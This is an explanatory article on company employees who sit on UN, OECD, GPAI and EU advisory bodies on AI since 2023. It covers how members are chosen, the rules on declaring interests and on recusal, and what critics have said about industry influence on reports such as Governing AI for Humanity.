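# Industry members on UN and intergovernmental AI advisory bodies since 2023

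## How company employees come to advise governments on AI, and the terms used

The United Nations, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries) and a set of governments led by the United Kingdom get advice on artificial intelligence policy from outside experts through panels, expert networks and jointly commissioned reports. Some of these experts work for companies that develop or sell AI. They are full members of some bodies and only comment on drafts for others, while one EU panel excludes them.

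| Body | Who created it, and when | Size | Task | Company employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-Level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) | UN Secretary-General, October 2023 | 39 members | Recommend how countries should govern AI together | Members |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) | UN General Assembly, August 2025; members appointed February 2026 | 40 members | Assess the research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts every year | Members |
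| International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) | UK government, with 28 countries and the EU, November 2023 | Over 30 writers | Summarise the science on advanced AI and its risks | Reviewers |
| OECD.AI Network of Experts | OECD | A network, with no fixed number of seats | Advise the OECD on AI policy | Members |
| Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) | Governments, announced 2018; absorbed by the OECD in 2024 | 28 countries and the EU, with expert groups | Carry out applied research on AI | Members of the expert groups |
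| Scientific panel under the EU's AI Act | EU, by a law of 2024 | Set by the European Commission | Advise on the most general AI models | Excluded if they work for an AI provider |

The Secretary-General chose the Advisory Body's members from more than 2,000 nominations, and they came from government, civil society and the private sector, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. One of the body's recommendations led to the Scientific Panel. Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, also lists the private sector among the panel's sources of members. The AI for Good Global Commission of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, is furthest from the EU's exclusion rule because its members include company chief executives.

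### Why advisory bodies want people from the companies

Governments take advice from company employees because the companies know things that hardly anyone else does. Private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), so they make most of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. The panel also found that companies largely design the safety tests they have to pass, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share.

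An advisory body that had no industry members and read only published research would lag behind the technology. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) write in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that a scientific report limited to peer-reviewed work misses the most current information, which companies hold as trade secrets. If the report's writers ask companies for that information, conflicts of interest, legal worries and competition can skew what they get.

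Companies whose employees advise governments on AI would also have to follow any resulting rules. A mandatory test is easier to defend in parliament if advisers find that a risk is severe and that inspectors could test for it, and harder if they find the evidence too thin. This is why people worry about regulatory capture, in which public bodies end up serving the industry they oversee.

The case for giving company employees seats on advisory bodies conflates know-how with access to data. Employees know how large models are trained, which safeguards are practical and what a proposed test would cost. But unpublished results belong to their employers, and a scientist who sits on a panel as an individual normally has no right to share them, so a seat provides less unpublished evidence than one might expect. Pouget and colleagues discuss having trusted intermediaries collect data from companies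 and, where necessary, filter and anonymise it before passing it on, which would not require anyone from a company to have a seat. Know-how is still a reason to give employees seats, but its strength depends on the subject, since universities have many people who study AI and jobs but few who have trained a frontier model.

### What the terms mean

A company member is a full member of an advisory body who, while serving, works for a company that develops or sells AI. The term excludes a professor who left Google five years ago and a professor whose laboratory depends on Google's funding, though the second may well have an interest to declare.

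A company reviewer comments on a draft but has no say over the final text. The second Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 companies as industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writing team kept full discretion over the content and used comments where it saw fit.

Members who serve in a personal capacity must give the body their own judgement and do not speak for any employer or government. The members of the High-Level Advisory Body on AI state in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, that they took part "not as representatives of their respective organizations". A representative presents the view of a company, a trade association or a state, and can take instructions from it. The OECD printed a group or delegation next to each expert's name for an earlier AI group, so a vice-minister from Seoul appears under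 Korea.

Members who serve in a personal capacity should give their own views, not their employer's, but their employer may still pay their salary. The United Nations (2026) blurred this distinction in a press release saying that members of the Scientific Panel serve "in their personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution". The personal-capacity rule cannot make that claim of independence true of a member who has an employer.

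A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal interest that could affect a member's impartiality, whether or not it does, so saying that a member has one does not accuse them of wrongdoing. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 30.5.2016 establishing horizontal rules on the creation and operation* (2016), which sets the general rules for its expert groups, also includes interests that others could reasonably perceive as compromising. An interest creates a conflict only if it is relevant to the panel's work. Shares in an AI company would matter on a panel about AI licences but hardly at all on one about fishing quotas.

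A declaration of interests is a member's written statement of such interests. Who can read it varies widely. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) note in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' forms in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change collects them in confidence for a standing committee to review.

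Recusal means withdrawing from a discussion or decision that involves one's own interests. Declaring an interest informs others but does not by itself remove the member from the decision. A body can require members to declare interests without having a rule on recusal.

"Balance" means that seats are spread across certain categories, so the term says little unless those categories are named. The Commission's 2016 rules provide for a spread of expertise, regions and "areas of interest", with a target of at least 40% of each sex. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution behind the Scientific Panel, provides for balance by geography and sex and a range of disciplines, and allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. It sets no quota by sector, so a panel could meet all these conditions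 and still draw many of its members from different companies.

### An invented case: the scientist and the licence

Suppose a government asks an advisory group whether developers should need a licence to train the largest models. One member is a scientist who works for a company that would need the licence and is paid partly in company shares.

When a company scientist serves in a personal capacity, the employer may not give them instructions for the role. The scientist can contradict the company's public position and still be doing what the group expects. But they still hold their shares in the company and have the same outlook. Someone who has spent ten years inside a lab may sincerely believe that the lab's own safety tests are good enough.

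A declaration records the scientist's job and shares. If the group publishes it, a journalist or a rival expert can take those interests into account when reading the advice. If only the secretariat holds it, its effect depends on what the secretariat does with it. In both cases the scientist continues to draft and vote. The form also doesn't show whether the interest favours or opposes the licence. A big company might oppose the licence because of its cost, or support it because smaller rivals would struggle to get one.

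Recusal is stronger. The scientist leaves the room when the licence comes up, so their interest cannot directly influence the vote. But the group may then lose the only person who knows when during a training run an inspector could usefully step in. Partial recusal avoids some of this problem by letting the scientist answer questions but not take part in the drafting or the vote. That works for one member, but if half the group has the same interest, only the other half is left to draft and vote.

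Balancing membership across sectors would add someone who can challenge the company's employee, perhaps a university engineer who thinks the company's tests are weak. There may be other good reasons to balance membership across regions, but doing so wouldn't specifically address this problem.

The group could also take the scientist off the panel and ask the company to review the draft. The company would then have no vote, and the authors could ignore its comments. But suppose the scientist writes that the test proposed for the licence is technically unworkable, and that the proof is in the company's unpublished results. The authors cannot check this, so they have to decide how far to trust a party with money at stake, much as they did when the scientist was on the panel.

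### Four questions, tried on the EU's 2018 expert group

So no single safeguard is enough. Tucker and colleagues likewise think disclosure means little without a conflict-of-interest committee, recusal rules and attention to balance among authors. To judge a body, one needs to know who sits on it, what members declare and to whom, what a member with an interest may decide, and who controls the final text.

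The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which began work in 2018, is a good test case because its rules distinguished members serving in a personal capacity from those representing an organization more clearly than the UN's rules do. Its job was to write ethics guidelines for AI and to recommend policy and investment.

The European Commission planned for up to 30 members in its expert group on AI and offered three types of seat, according to its *Call for applications for the selection of members*. Type A members served in a personal capacity, independently and in the public interest. Type B members represented an interest shared by several organisations. Type C members were organisations, including companies, that each acted through a named person. AlgorithmWatch, a civil society group, was a Type C member. The Commission appointed 52 experts from nearly 500 applications,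 as it announced in *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). Google, IBM, Bosch, BMW and SAP had people in the group, according to VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board*.

The group's membership changed over time. *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (2022), a reply to a question from the European Parliament, gives a final membership of 50, of whom 23 came from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies. EUobserver's investigation, *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), counted 26 business representatives among 56 members. The totals probably differ because of the turnover, and industry's share is about 46% in both. Breton defended this mix by saying the group's work went well beyond ethics, and that covering it properly took companies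 of different sizes from different sectors. Thibault Weber, who sat for the European Trade Union Confederation, thought six people from civil society was "very, very low". According to internal documents reported by EUobserver, the Commission had first planned for more civil society experts and fewer companies.

Only Type A applicants had to declare their interests. Their form went back five years and covered jobs, consultancies, research funding (the applicant's own or the institution's), patents and the interests of close family. They also had to declare current holdings above €10,000 in any one relevant firm. A company in a Type C seat instead had to join the EU's lobbying register and name the interest it represented, which makes sense because its delegate was clearly not neutral. On the UN's two panels, every member serves in a personal capacity, including company employees, so their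 formal status does not show readers that they may not be neutral.

The call promised that Type A declarations would be public for as long as the member held the seat. When EUobserver asked for them, the Commission refused because they contained personal data. The refusal may have technically kept the promise if the request came after the group had disbanded, but it left outsiders with only Breton's word that officials had checked the forms. EUobserver counted at least nine academics and civil society members whose institutions had funding ties to big technology companies, which a tally of industry seats would miss. One of them, Andrea Renda, held a "Google Chair" at the College of Europe throughout. Renda saw no conflict and said that Google had never interfered.

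Under the 2016 rules, officials who found that a Type A applicant had a conflict of interest could reject the applicant, bar them from certain drafting, discussions or votes, or move them to a Type B seat, where they would openly represent an interest. Officials also had to record the conflict and how they handled it. Members who represented a company or trade association faced no such limits and voted like everyone else.

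Under the rules of procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, members adopted reports by consensus as far as possible and otherwise by simple majority, and the losing side could attach its reasons. Industry held 23 of the 50 votes, too few to carry a vote alone, but the search for consensus gave it influence beyond its votes. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who led the work on uses of AI that the EU should forbid outright, told EUobserver that industry members threatened to walk out if the word "non-negotiable" stayed in the text, and that the chair, a former Nokia executive, told him to remove it. The group's deliberations were confidential, so this account relies on what members later told a reporter. Company members did not win every argument. When Google's delegate suggested pasting part of Google's own ethics guidelines into the text, the others refused.

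## The UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI, 2023 to 2024

UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced the High-Level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023, five years after the European Commission set up its own expert group, and gave it a one-year mandate. One of its two chairs was a Google executive, who served in a personal capacity like every other member. Its members published an interim report in December 2023 and a final one in September 2024, both called *Governing AI for Humanity*.

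### How Guterres chose 39 people

An early UN notice, *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, described plans for a body of up to 32 experts. The terms of reference, printed at the back of the body's interim report, raised this to 38 members plus a secretary. Guterres picked the members from governments' nominations and responses to a public call. About one in fifty of the more than 2,000 nominations led to a seat.

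The single-page terms require balance by gender, age, region and area of expertise. They also list governments, the private sector, civil society and academia as the sectors members should come from, but set no number for each, so Guterres could have appointed one company employee or fifteen without breaking them. They also do not require the UN to publish who nominated whom. That would be worth knowing for the company members, since nomination by an employer is rather different from nomination by a government that values their research.

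Guterres was proud of the body's makeup. At a press event in Davos in January 2024, he pointed out that it had one more woman than men and an even split between North and South. He also listed the four sectors, but without figures (United Nations, *Secretary-General's joint press encounter with members of the UN High-level Advisory Body*).

### Five company members, one of them a chair

The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists each member's job on the day of the announcement. Five of the 39 members worked for companies that develop or sell AI.

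| Member | Employer in October 2023 | Post |
|---|---|---|
| James Manyika, co-chair | Google-Alphabet | Senior vice president |
| Natasha Crampton | Microsoft | Chief responsible AI officer |
| Mira Murati | OpenAI | Chief technology officer |
| Hiroaki Kitano | Sony Group | Chief technology officer |
| Nazneen Rajani | Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared models | Lead researcher |

That is 13% of the seats, compared with about 46% for industry on the EU's 2018 group. Going by the first job listed for each person, about fifteen members worked at universities or research institutes and nine for governments, parliaments or courts. Most of the others came from foundations and campaign groups. A few are hard to place, such as Ian Bremmer, whose firm Eurasia Group advises clients on political risk but does not sell AI. No one from Meta, Amazon, Anthropic or any Chinese company was a member,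 although two Chinese academics were.

Four of the five were senior executives, and their work for their employers overlapped heavily with their work for the UN. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* describes Crampton's office as setting Microsoft's approach to responsible AI and contributing to the discussion about new laws and standards. That work made her knowledge useful to the body and created the kind of overlap that a declaration of interests is meant to record.

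Rajani changed employer during the term. She appears on the later UN list as founder and chief executive of Collinear AI, which helps businesses adopt open-source language models, so she remained a company member. Murati was still listed at OpenAI, and in late September 2024, days after the final report came out, she announced that she was leaving. The other co-chair, Carme Artigas, was Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI when Guterres appointed her, but she had left that office by the Davos event. After she left, the co-chairs were a serving Google executive and a former official. The terms have no rule on what happens when a member changes jobs.

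Here too, counting employers misses other commercial ties, and the UN's biographies include quite a few. Andreas Krause, a professor at ETH Zurich, co-founded the AI company LatticeFlow. Jaan Tallinn, listed as co-founder of a Cambridge research centre, invests in start-ups and used to be an investor director of DeepMind. Sharad Sharma has made more than two dozen angel investments. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher in Pretoria, consults extensively for the private sector on the ethics of new technology, and Wendy Hall advises "numerous global companies". None of this is improper, and the UN published it, but biographies are a poor substitute for declarations of interests. Tallinn's and Sharma's do not show which AI companies they hold shares in, and no member's biography gives an amount.

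Manyika's position as co-chair may have given industry more influence than the 13% suggests. The terms provide for two co-chairs and an Executive Committee that includes every stakeholder group, so companies were assured representation on the committee. The terms do not define what the chairs or the committee may decide, and the annexes do not name the committee's members. Chairs generally have a lot of influence over the agenda and when discussion ends. A member of the EU group later accused its chair of making him remove a word that industry disliked. Nobody has published a comparable account of Manyika.

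Manyika did speak for the body in public. He presented the interim report in Davos and was one of four members who signed Bremmer, Artigas and colleagues' op-ed *What Global AI Governance Must Do*, which proposed five principles for policymakers. He was also vice-chair of the committee that advises the US president on AI. In Davos he treated such overlaps as a strength, because members brought in what they had learned in other negotiations. That is a fair point about expertise, but the overlap also meant that one Google executive was helping to advise the US government and the UN on AI at the same time.

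### What the terms required of members

The only safeguard of independence in the terms of reference is that members serve in a personal capacity. The terms contain no duty to declare interests and no recusal rule. They do not specify who should judge whether a member has a conflict of interest, or what that member may still decide. UN officials may have asked candidates about their interests in private, but no member's declaration or record of a recusal appears to be public. The European Commission's 2018 form could have served as a model.

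The omission is a little odd, because the members argued in their interim report that any global institution for AI must be accountable to be legitimate, and that it should earn people's trust "including by preventing conflicts of interest". They were writing about future institutions, but the point applies just as well to an advisory body co-chaired by a Google executive.

The final report discusses the concentration of power in a few technology companies and cites a warning from the UK's competition authority about the market for the most advanced models. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all have an obvious interest in that subject. A recusal rule would have required someone to decide whether their three employees could help draft those passages or only answer questions about them. Without one, that decision was left to the members themselves.

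The terms are just as brief about money. A small secretariat in the office of the UN's technology envoy supported the body, and "extrabudgetary donor resources" paid for it, meaning gifts on top of the UN's regular budget. The UN's early notice had called for outside support for the body's operations and secretariat. The two documents don't rule out money from AI companies, but this gap in the rules is not evidence that any company gave some, and neither document mentions one that did.

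One clause in the terms favours industry more openly. It requires the body to "fully respect" the prerogatives of countries, regions and industry in the governance of AI, but the terms do not explain what an industry prerogative is. The clause is probably meant mildly, since it appears in a paragraph about not duplicating the work of other forums, but read strictly it would require members to leave alone whatever companies already decide for themselves. If the body's reports are cautious about regulating companies, some of that caution may come from the UN's own instructions rather than from the five company members. Manyika told reporters in Davos that the only instruction was to be independent, ambitious and bold, but the terms contained at least one other, to respect industry's prerogatives.

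### A consensus of the majority

Both reports carry nearly the same disclaimer. In the final one, the High-Level Advisory Body on AI describes the text as "a majority consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. Members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" ("unilateral" is presumably an error for "unanimous"). The wording also does not imply that the members' organisations endorse the report.

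"Majority consensus" is a strange phrase, because a consensus normally means that nobody objects strongly enough to block a text, while a majority means that some members were outvoted. The terms of reference have no voting rule, so it isn't clear how the body established that a majority agreed, or on what. The final report has annexes on its consultations and expert surveys but none for dissenting views, whereas outvoted members of the EU's group could attach their reasons.

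The disclaimer allows members to sign the report despite their differences. Crampton can sign without committing Microsoft to it, and a human rights lawyer can sign without accepting every sentence that Crampton supported. But it also means that readers cannot tell from the report whether the Google co-chair backed or opposed the passages on corporate power.

A *Financial Times* journalist in Davos asked what members had disagreed about. Manyika named three differences. Members from the global South tended to be optimistic about AI but worried about being left out. Some members wanted to concentrate on long-term risks and others on present ones. And some wanted to copy an existing institution straight away, while others wanted to work out first what it should do. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, said she was struck by how harmonious the group had been. Neither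 mentioned any disagreement between company members and the rest. There may have been none, or nobody may have wanted to discuss it at a press event with the Secretary-General in the room.

Guterres gave the strongest assurance of independence. He said that he had given no instructions and that people argued from their own ideas, not from the programme or interest of any entity. But he was answering a question about China, not about companies. He also said he had interacted with the group only twice, whereas by Manyika's count its members had held about 400 meetings. Kitano, Sony's technology chief, addressed company influence more directly when he described the group's view as that of independent individuals and not of the organisations behind them. He was restating the personal-capacity rule that bound him, so his statement has some value as evidence, but it can't show how well the rule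 worked.

### What the final report asked of companies

The body made seven recommendations: an international scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a network of training centres, a global fund, a framework for training data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. Several affect companies, and in each of those cases the members stopped short of recommending a stronger measure.

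| Subject | What the members recommended | What they left out or declined |
|---|---|---|
| Serious AI incidents | Voluntary sharing at the policy dialogue | A duty to report |
| Technical standards | A forum where standards bodies, companies and civil society compare and debate them | Power to make any standard binding |
| Training data | Common standards on where data comes from, model contracts and data trusts | A requirement for binding law, and any new data rights |
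| Computing power | A fund taking public and private contributions, with company people on its board | Guaranteed access to the most advanced computing |
| Competition | Help for local start-ups to get training data from abroad | Antitrust measures, which they left to national and regional authorities |
| Enforcement | An AI office to coordinate UN work | An agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce |

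None of the seven recommendations would by itself impose a legal duty on an AI company. Companies would gain places on the standards exchange and the fund's board, and the policy dialogue would include time for their views and those of civil society.

This is a good result for the companies, but that doesn't show their employees brought it about. The members said the consultations had made it clear to them that the case for an agency with enforcement powers "has not been made thus far" and that governments had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. They wanted proposals that the UN could carry out within about a year. Their explanation is quite believable, because governments would have to pay for an agency and submit to it, and many dislike the idea of UN inspectors for reasons unrelated to Google. Still, the members asked for less than they could have, since their terms of reference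 had expressly invited detailed recommendations on the functions, form and timeline of a new international agency.

The report's criticism of the AI industry also makes it less likely that companies controlled it. The members wrote that the concentration of decision-making in the industry "cannot be justified" and that compliance with AI principles often depends on goodwill. They called the market in training data something of a "wild west". The proposed fund is partly meant to weaken the hold of a handful of technology companies by giving others the means to build and test models, and the members wanted the data framework to include safeguards against capture by commercial interests. Company members put their names to these criticisms and proposals, subject to the disclaimer.

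Still, harsh criticism matters less if the remedies are mild, because a company can live with a paragraph about its excessive power much more easily than with a merger ban. If company members did influence the report, the remedies would be the place to look for evidence, but the report doesn't record how members settled on them.

The members wrote that AI might eventually require stronger measures, including verification, enforcement and remedies for harm, and that their assessment could change if the risks became more acute.

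### The two wordings of function 7

In the interim report, the members listed seven functions for a future system of AI governance and arranged them by "institutional hardness", from a regular scientific assessment of AI at the soft end to function 7, on compliance and accountability, at the hard end. Two copies of the report word the heading of function 7 differently. One has "through binding norms" and the other has "based on norms", a difference that looks, at first sight, like a concession to industry.

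The "binding" wording is probably older. On 21 December 2023, the day the report came out, the UN press office summarised the function as "developing binding accountability norms" in *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (United Nations, 2023). It may well have been working from the binding heading. Four months later, *AI Global Governance* (2024), by the civil society groups Global Partners Digital and ECNL, listed the function as "based on norms". *United Nations Publishes Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*, an undated alert from the consultancy Access Partnership, uses the same wording.

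Some evidence points the other way. In the typeset edition of the report, dated December 2023, the headings for functions 4 and 5 are shorter on the contents page than in the text and leave out, for example, the sharing of open-source models. This suggests that the contents page preserves an earlier draft, yet it already has "based on norms" for function 7. The press release could also be a loose paraphrase of the section itself, which does discuss binding norms. So the order is likely but not certain, and if someone did soften the heading, they may have done it before the launch or very soon after.

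Neither the typeset edition nor the press release gives a reason for a change. One possible innocent explanation is that an editor wanted the heading to fit the paragraph below it. "Through binding norms" is stronger than that paragraph, in which the members wrote that they "cannot rule out" a need for legally binding norms and enforcement at the global level, and that non-binding norms could also play an important part, alone or in combination with binding ones.

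Although the heading was milder, the members still listed enforcement in the table below it as a possible function, one that would take more than three years to set up. After the interim report came out, Artigas warned at the World Governments Summit that recommendations like these must eventually become binding or they will be irrelevant, TIME reported.

Attributing the change to a company member would require a marked-up draft, minutes, or an account from someone present, and none of these is public. Government members had their own reasons to prefer the softer wording, since binding global norms would constrain states too.

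### What critics said, and what they didn't

There is little published criticism of the company seats, and there seems to be even less of Manyika as co-chair. Critics who wrote at length mostly wrote about the contents of the reports. The press did notice the executives, though. The day after the body's launch, SiliconANGLE (2023) named Murati, Manyika and Crampton as prominent tech executives on it. The final report also drew over 275 news items around its launch, according to *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an entry in the OECD's policy database.

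Among them, David Kaye, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, wrote in the most detail. Kaye (2024), in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, published on 14 February, welcomed much of the text, including its focus on countries outside the main centres of AI. He objected that its recommendations did not match the problem it identified. The members had started from the concentration of power in a few companies and states, yet they never raised competition policy, the usual tool against concentrated corporate power. They recommended "interoperable" rules instead, meaning national rules that fit together across borders. Kaye asked what such rules would achieve apart from making life more predictable for multinational corporations. A country with strict data protection might have good reasons to keep rules that fit badly with its neighbour's.

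He also warned against leaving AI governance to states alone, because large corporations already get special access to governments. He wanted civil society groups and academics to have formal seats in any future institution, and even to chair its bodies. He did not call for the company members to leave the Advisory Body.

The final report addresses some of Kaye's criticisms. The members explicitly left competition policy to national and regional authorities, though Kaye might reasonably find that unsatisfying. On interoperability, they argued that common ground would prevent a race to the bottom between countries as well as reduce friction across borders. Kaye had also complained that the interim report never mentioned the UN's human rights office, and the final report names it as one source of staff for the new AI office.

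Interoperability seems to have had wide support, even if it also suited Google. Manyika, a Google executive, said in Davos that none of the governments that had commented wanted a patchwork of rules, and that companies and academics felt the same. Guterres had also noticed a lot of interest in the subject among the members.

Other critics said even less about who should have seats. IT for Change, an Indian digital rights group, asked for a rights-based approach, protection of people's right to take part in democratic debate about AI, and more attention to ecological harm. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* attacked governments for treating company executives as impartial experts while those executives were selling AI products. That argument would apply to four of the Advisory Body's members, but the article draws its examples from the US and British governments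 and never mentions the body.

The UN had little direct criticism to answer. The statements in Davos about independence came closest to a reply, but they responded to questions about disagreements, other AI forums and China. Campaigners addressed company influence directly only when governments began to negotiate the successor panel. ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025) called for safeguards against corporate capture and for continuing disclosure of interests, and CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design* reports a demand to exclude industry-backed members from the panel.

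## Expert groups of the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI

Governments and four outside committees, one of which represents business, choose most of the OECD's AI experts, whereas Guterres appointed every member of the Advisory Body himself. The OECD's network of experts first met in early 2020 and is divided into groups on subjects such as AI incidents and the long-term future of the technology. The experts are unpaid. They advise the OECD's staff and its committees of government officials, but can't issue guidance in the OECD's name.

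### Three ways in for a company employee

Under terms of reference the OECD published in July 2024, governments, the European Commission and the four committees can nominate experts to these groups (OECD, 2024). The committees represent business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community. The business committee is Business at OECD, though many documents still use its older abbreviation, BIAC. Business at OECD says its members also attend the OECD's meetings on digital policy.

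A nomination is an email describing the candidate's qualifications. OECD staff forward it to the relevant group's co-chairs, who decide whether to invite the person. Staff and co-chairs can also approach people directly if a group lacks certain expertise or has too few members of a certain kind. A company employee can therefore join a group through the business committee, through a government or by direct invitation.

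How someone joined a group can indicate why they were chosen. Business at OECD (BIAC) presumably nominates a policy manager to represent industry's view, whereas a co-chair might invite a company scientist because of a paper they wrote. The OECD used to show how members had joined. In its list for the group that did the preparatory work for its 2019 AI principles, it identified Barry O'Brien of IBM and Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft with BIAC, and DeepMind's participant as an invited expert.

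Profiles on the OECD's website can be less informative. One, for a former participant from the Partnership on AI, gives two expert groups and the stakeholder type "civil society", but does not name a nominator or list any interests. The label is defensible because the Partnership is a non-profit, but large technology companies founded it, and a reader who counted industry seats by label would miss that.

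The terms do limit each committee to two members per group, with any further nominees joining as observers. This does little to cap industry participation, because under the terms there is "no substantive difference" between members and observers. Members only have priority when a room is too small, and the groups meet mostly by video. The terms also do not limit how many company employees may join by the other two routes. OECD staff are supposed to seek balance across sectors, sexes, regions and disciplines, but they have no numerical targets for any of these.

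### Whom a nominee speaks for

The OECD's terms are rather muddled. They fall between the Advisory Body's rule that members serve in a personal capacity and the EU group's open mix of individuals and representatives.

Parts of the rules for the OECD's expert network treat experts as delegates. They describe the network as made up of "representatives" of governments, the private sector and other groups, and usually tie a person's place to their job. An expert who changes jobs must tell the OECD and the nominating body, which may then nominate someone else. This is a sensible rule that the Advisory Body lacked.

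But the same terms require experts to use their judgement "irrespective of personal interests and the interests of the entity" behind their appointment, which is very close to service in a personal capacity. So an IBM employee nominated by the business committee must set aside that committee's interests. This is an odd requirement for someone whose nominator can recommend a replacement at the end of each year, though perhaps many people can meet it.

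Experts must avoid conflicts of interest and the appearance of them, and must tell OECD staff and the co-chairs if one arises. Staff and co-chairs then deal with it case by case. The expert has "the option" of recusal, or can appoint a temporary replacement. Experts file no written declaration of interests, and no committee judges whether they should have recused themselves.

A temporary replacement works well when a delegate is ill, but it may do nothing to resolve a conflict of interest, because the terms don't prevent a company employee from sending a colleague. For example, if a member from a large developer steps aside from a discussion of whether developers should pay for outside audits, a colleague with the same conflict could take the seat.

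These weak rules are more tolerable because the experts don't control the final text. OECD staff draft the reports and present them to two bodies of government delegates, the Working Party on AI Governance and, above it, the Digital Policy Committee. The expert groups look for consensus, and "rough consensus" means that more than half agree. If they don't reach even that, staff can still use the discussion in a report, as long as they describe the disagreement neutrally.

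Outsiders can see little of what happens in these meetings. Staff record them for their own use, and any summary they publish attributes remarks only if the speaker agrees. If an industry member talked a group out of a proposal, the public record might show only that "some experts" had doubts.

### AI Futures, with an IBM co-chair

The OECD launched its Expert Group on AI Futures in 2023 to look further ahead than its other groups, as far as artificial general intelligence. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, is one of the three co-chairs. At the group's seventh meeting, in March 2025, the other two were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Michael Schönstein, who is responsible for digital policy at the German Federal Chancellery (OECD, 2025).

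The co-chairs helped choose the other members. In an OECD blog post announcing the group, they described working with the organisation's staff for several months to assemble people from governments, universities, civil society and "companies both big and small". They also looked for people who disagreed about AI. Balancing a group by opinion is less common than balancing it by region or sex, but arguably more useful here, since two company scientists can differ more about the dangers of advanced AI than a company scientist and a professor do. But this also gave an IBM executive a say in who would represent opposing views.

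The OECD lists the members of its Expert Group on AI Futures on its *AI Futures* web page. The trade outlet PPC Land reports in *OECD expert group maps future AI landscape* that seventy specialists worked on the group's main report. One in three co-chairs comes from industry, which follows from the terms of reference, which call for a balance of government, private sector and civil society among co-chairs. Under the terms, co-chairs help staff set a group's direction, and in this group they also propose the topics, according to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023). Meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it.

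The main report, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (OECD, 2024), came out in November 2024. The OECD (2024) explained at one of the group's meetings that members had first answered a survey covering 21 possible benefits of AI, 38 risks and 66 policy options. The final report lists ten of each. The risks include the concentration of power, and the priorities for governments include clearer liability rules, "red lines" that AI must not cross, and investment in AI safety.

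A group working for the benefit of AI companies would be unlikely to have started with liability. But these are only headings, and governments and companies usually argue about the details under them. "Clearer" liability rules could make developers pay for harm their models cause, or could establish that the customer pays. A company could support the heading and fight over the details later. In its announcement, the OECD describes the report as "informed by" the group's insights and doesn't name the committee that approved it.

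The group was still contributing in 2026. That February, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) set out four scenarios based on how AI innovation might speed up or slow down by the end of the decade. In acknowledgements that appear to belong to this paper, the OECD authors thank the AI Futures group for its comments and the Safety Report's writers for discussions and input. The OECD also nominates people to the Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice on the panel's members.

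Company members like Rossi have less power than their title suggests when their group only comments on a draft that others wrote. The co-chairs have more influence over the agenda than any reviewer does.

Companies can also publicize their part in the groups. Daniel Faggella, chief executive of the AI research firm Emerj, attended the AI Futures meeting of November 2024. *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge*, published on Emerj's website, describes the meeting and mentions his role in OECD work since 2018. The OECD's terms encourage experts to promote the groups' work on social media, provided they don't claim to represent the OECD.

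### AI incidents, with no company chair

The OECD doesn't always meet its goal of balance among co-chairs. Its group on AI incidents, which dates from January 2023, had four co-chairs, none of them from a company or civil society. OECD's *Expert Group on AI Incidents* lists Marko Grobelnik of Slovenia's Jozef Stefan Institute, Irina Orssich of the European Commission, and two US officials, Elham Tabassi and Mark Latonero.

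This group's best-known product is a set of definitions that governments can use if they want companies to report when AI causes harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) lists 43 contributors associated with the group. Eight of them, or about 19%, worked for commercial firms. Most of those eight don't fit the narrower idea of a company member, including those from the engineering firm Arup, the law firm DLA Piper and the furniture seller IKEA. Only three worked for firms that clearly develop or sell AI: IBM, the language technology company Tilde, and GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft and sells an AI coding assistant. Those three are 7% of the 43 contributors, compared with 13% on the UN's Advisory Body.

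The comparison is rough because the list is of contributors and may omit members who never said anything. It also leaves out industry input that came through Business at OECD. Perset and Aranda separately thank two people from that organization for their input, along with people from the trade union and civil society committees. The IBM contributor was Barry O'Brien, whom the business committee had nominated to the OECD's first AI group years earlier.

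Responsibility for this paper is unusually clear. Perset and Aranda, both OECD staff, led the drafting. The incidents group discussed the text at six meetings between March 2023 and February 2024, and government delegates on the Working Party on AI Governance discussed it or earlier versions at five. The Digital Policy Committee approved it on 14 March 2024, a stage at which no company member could have approved or blocked it.

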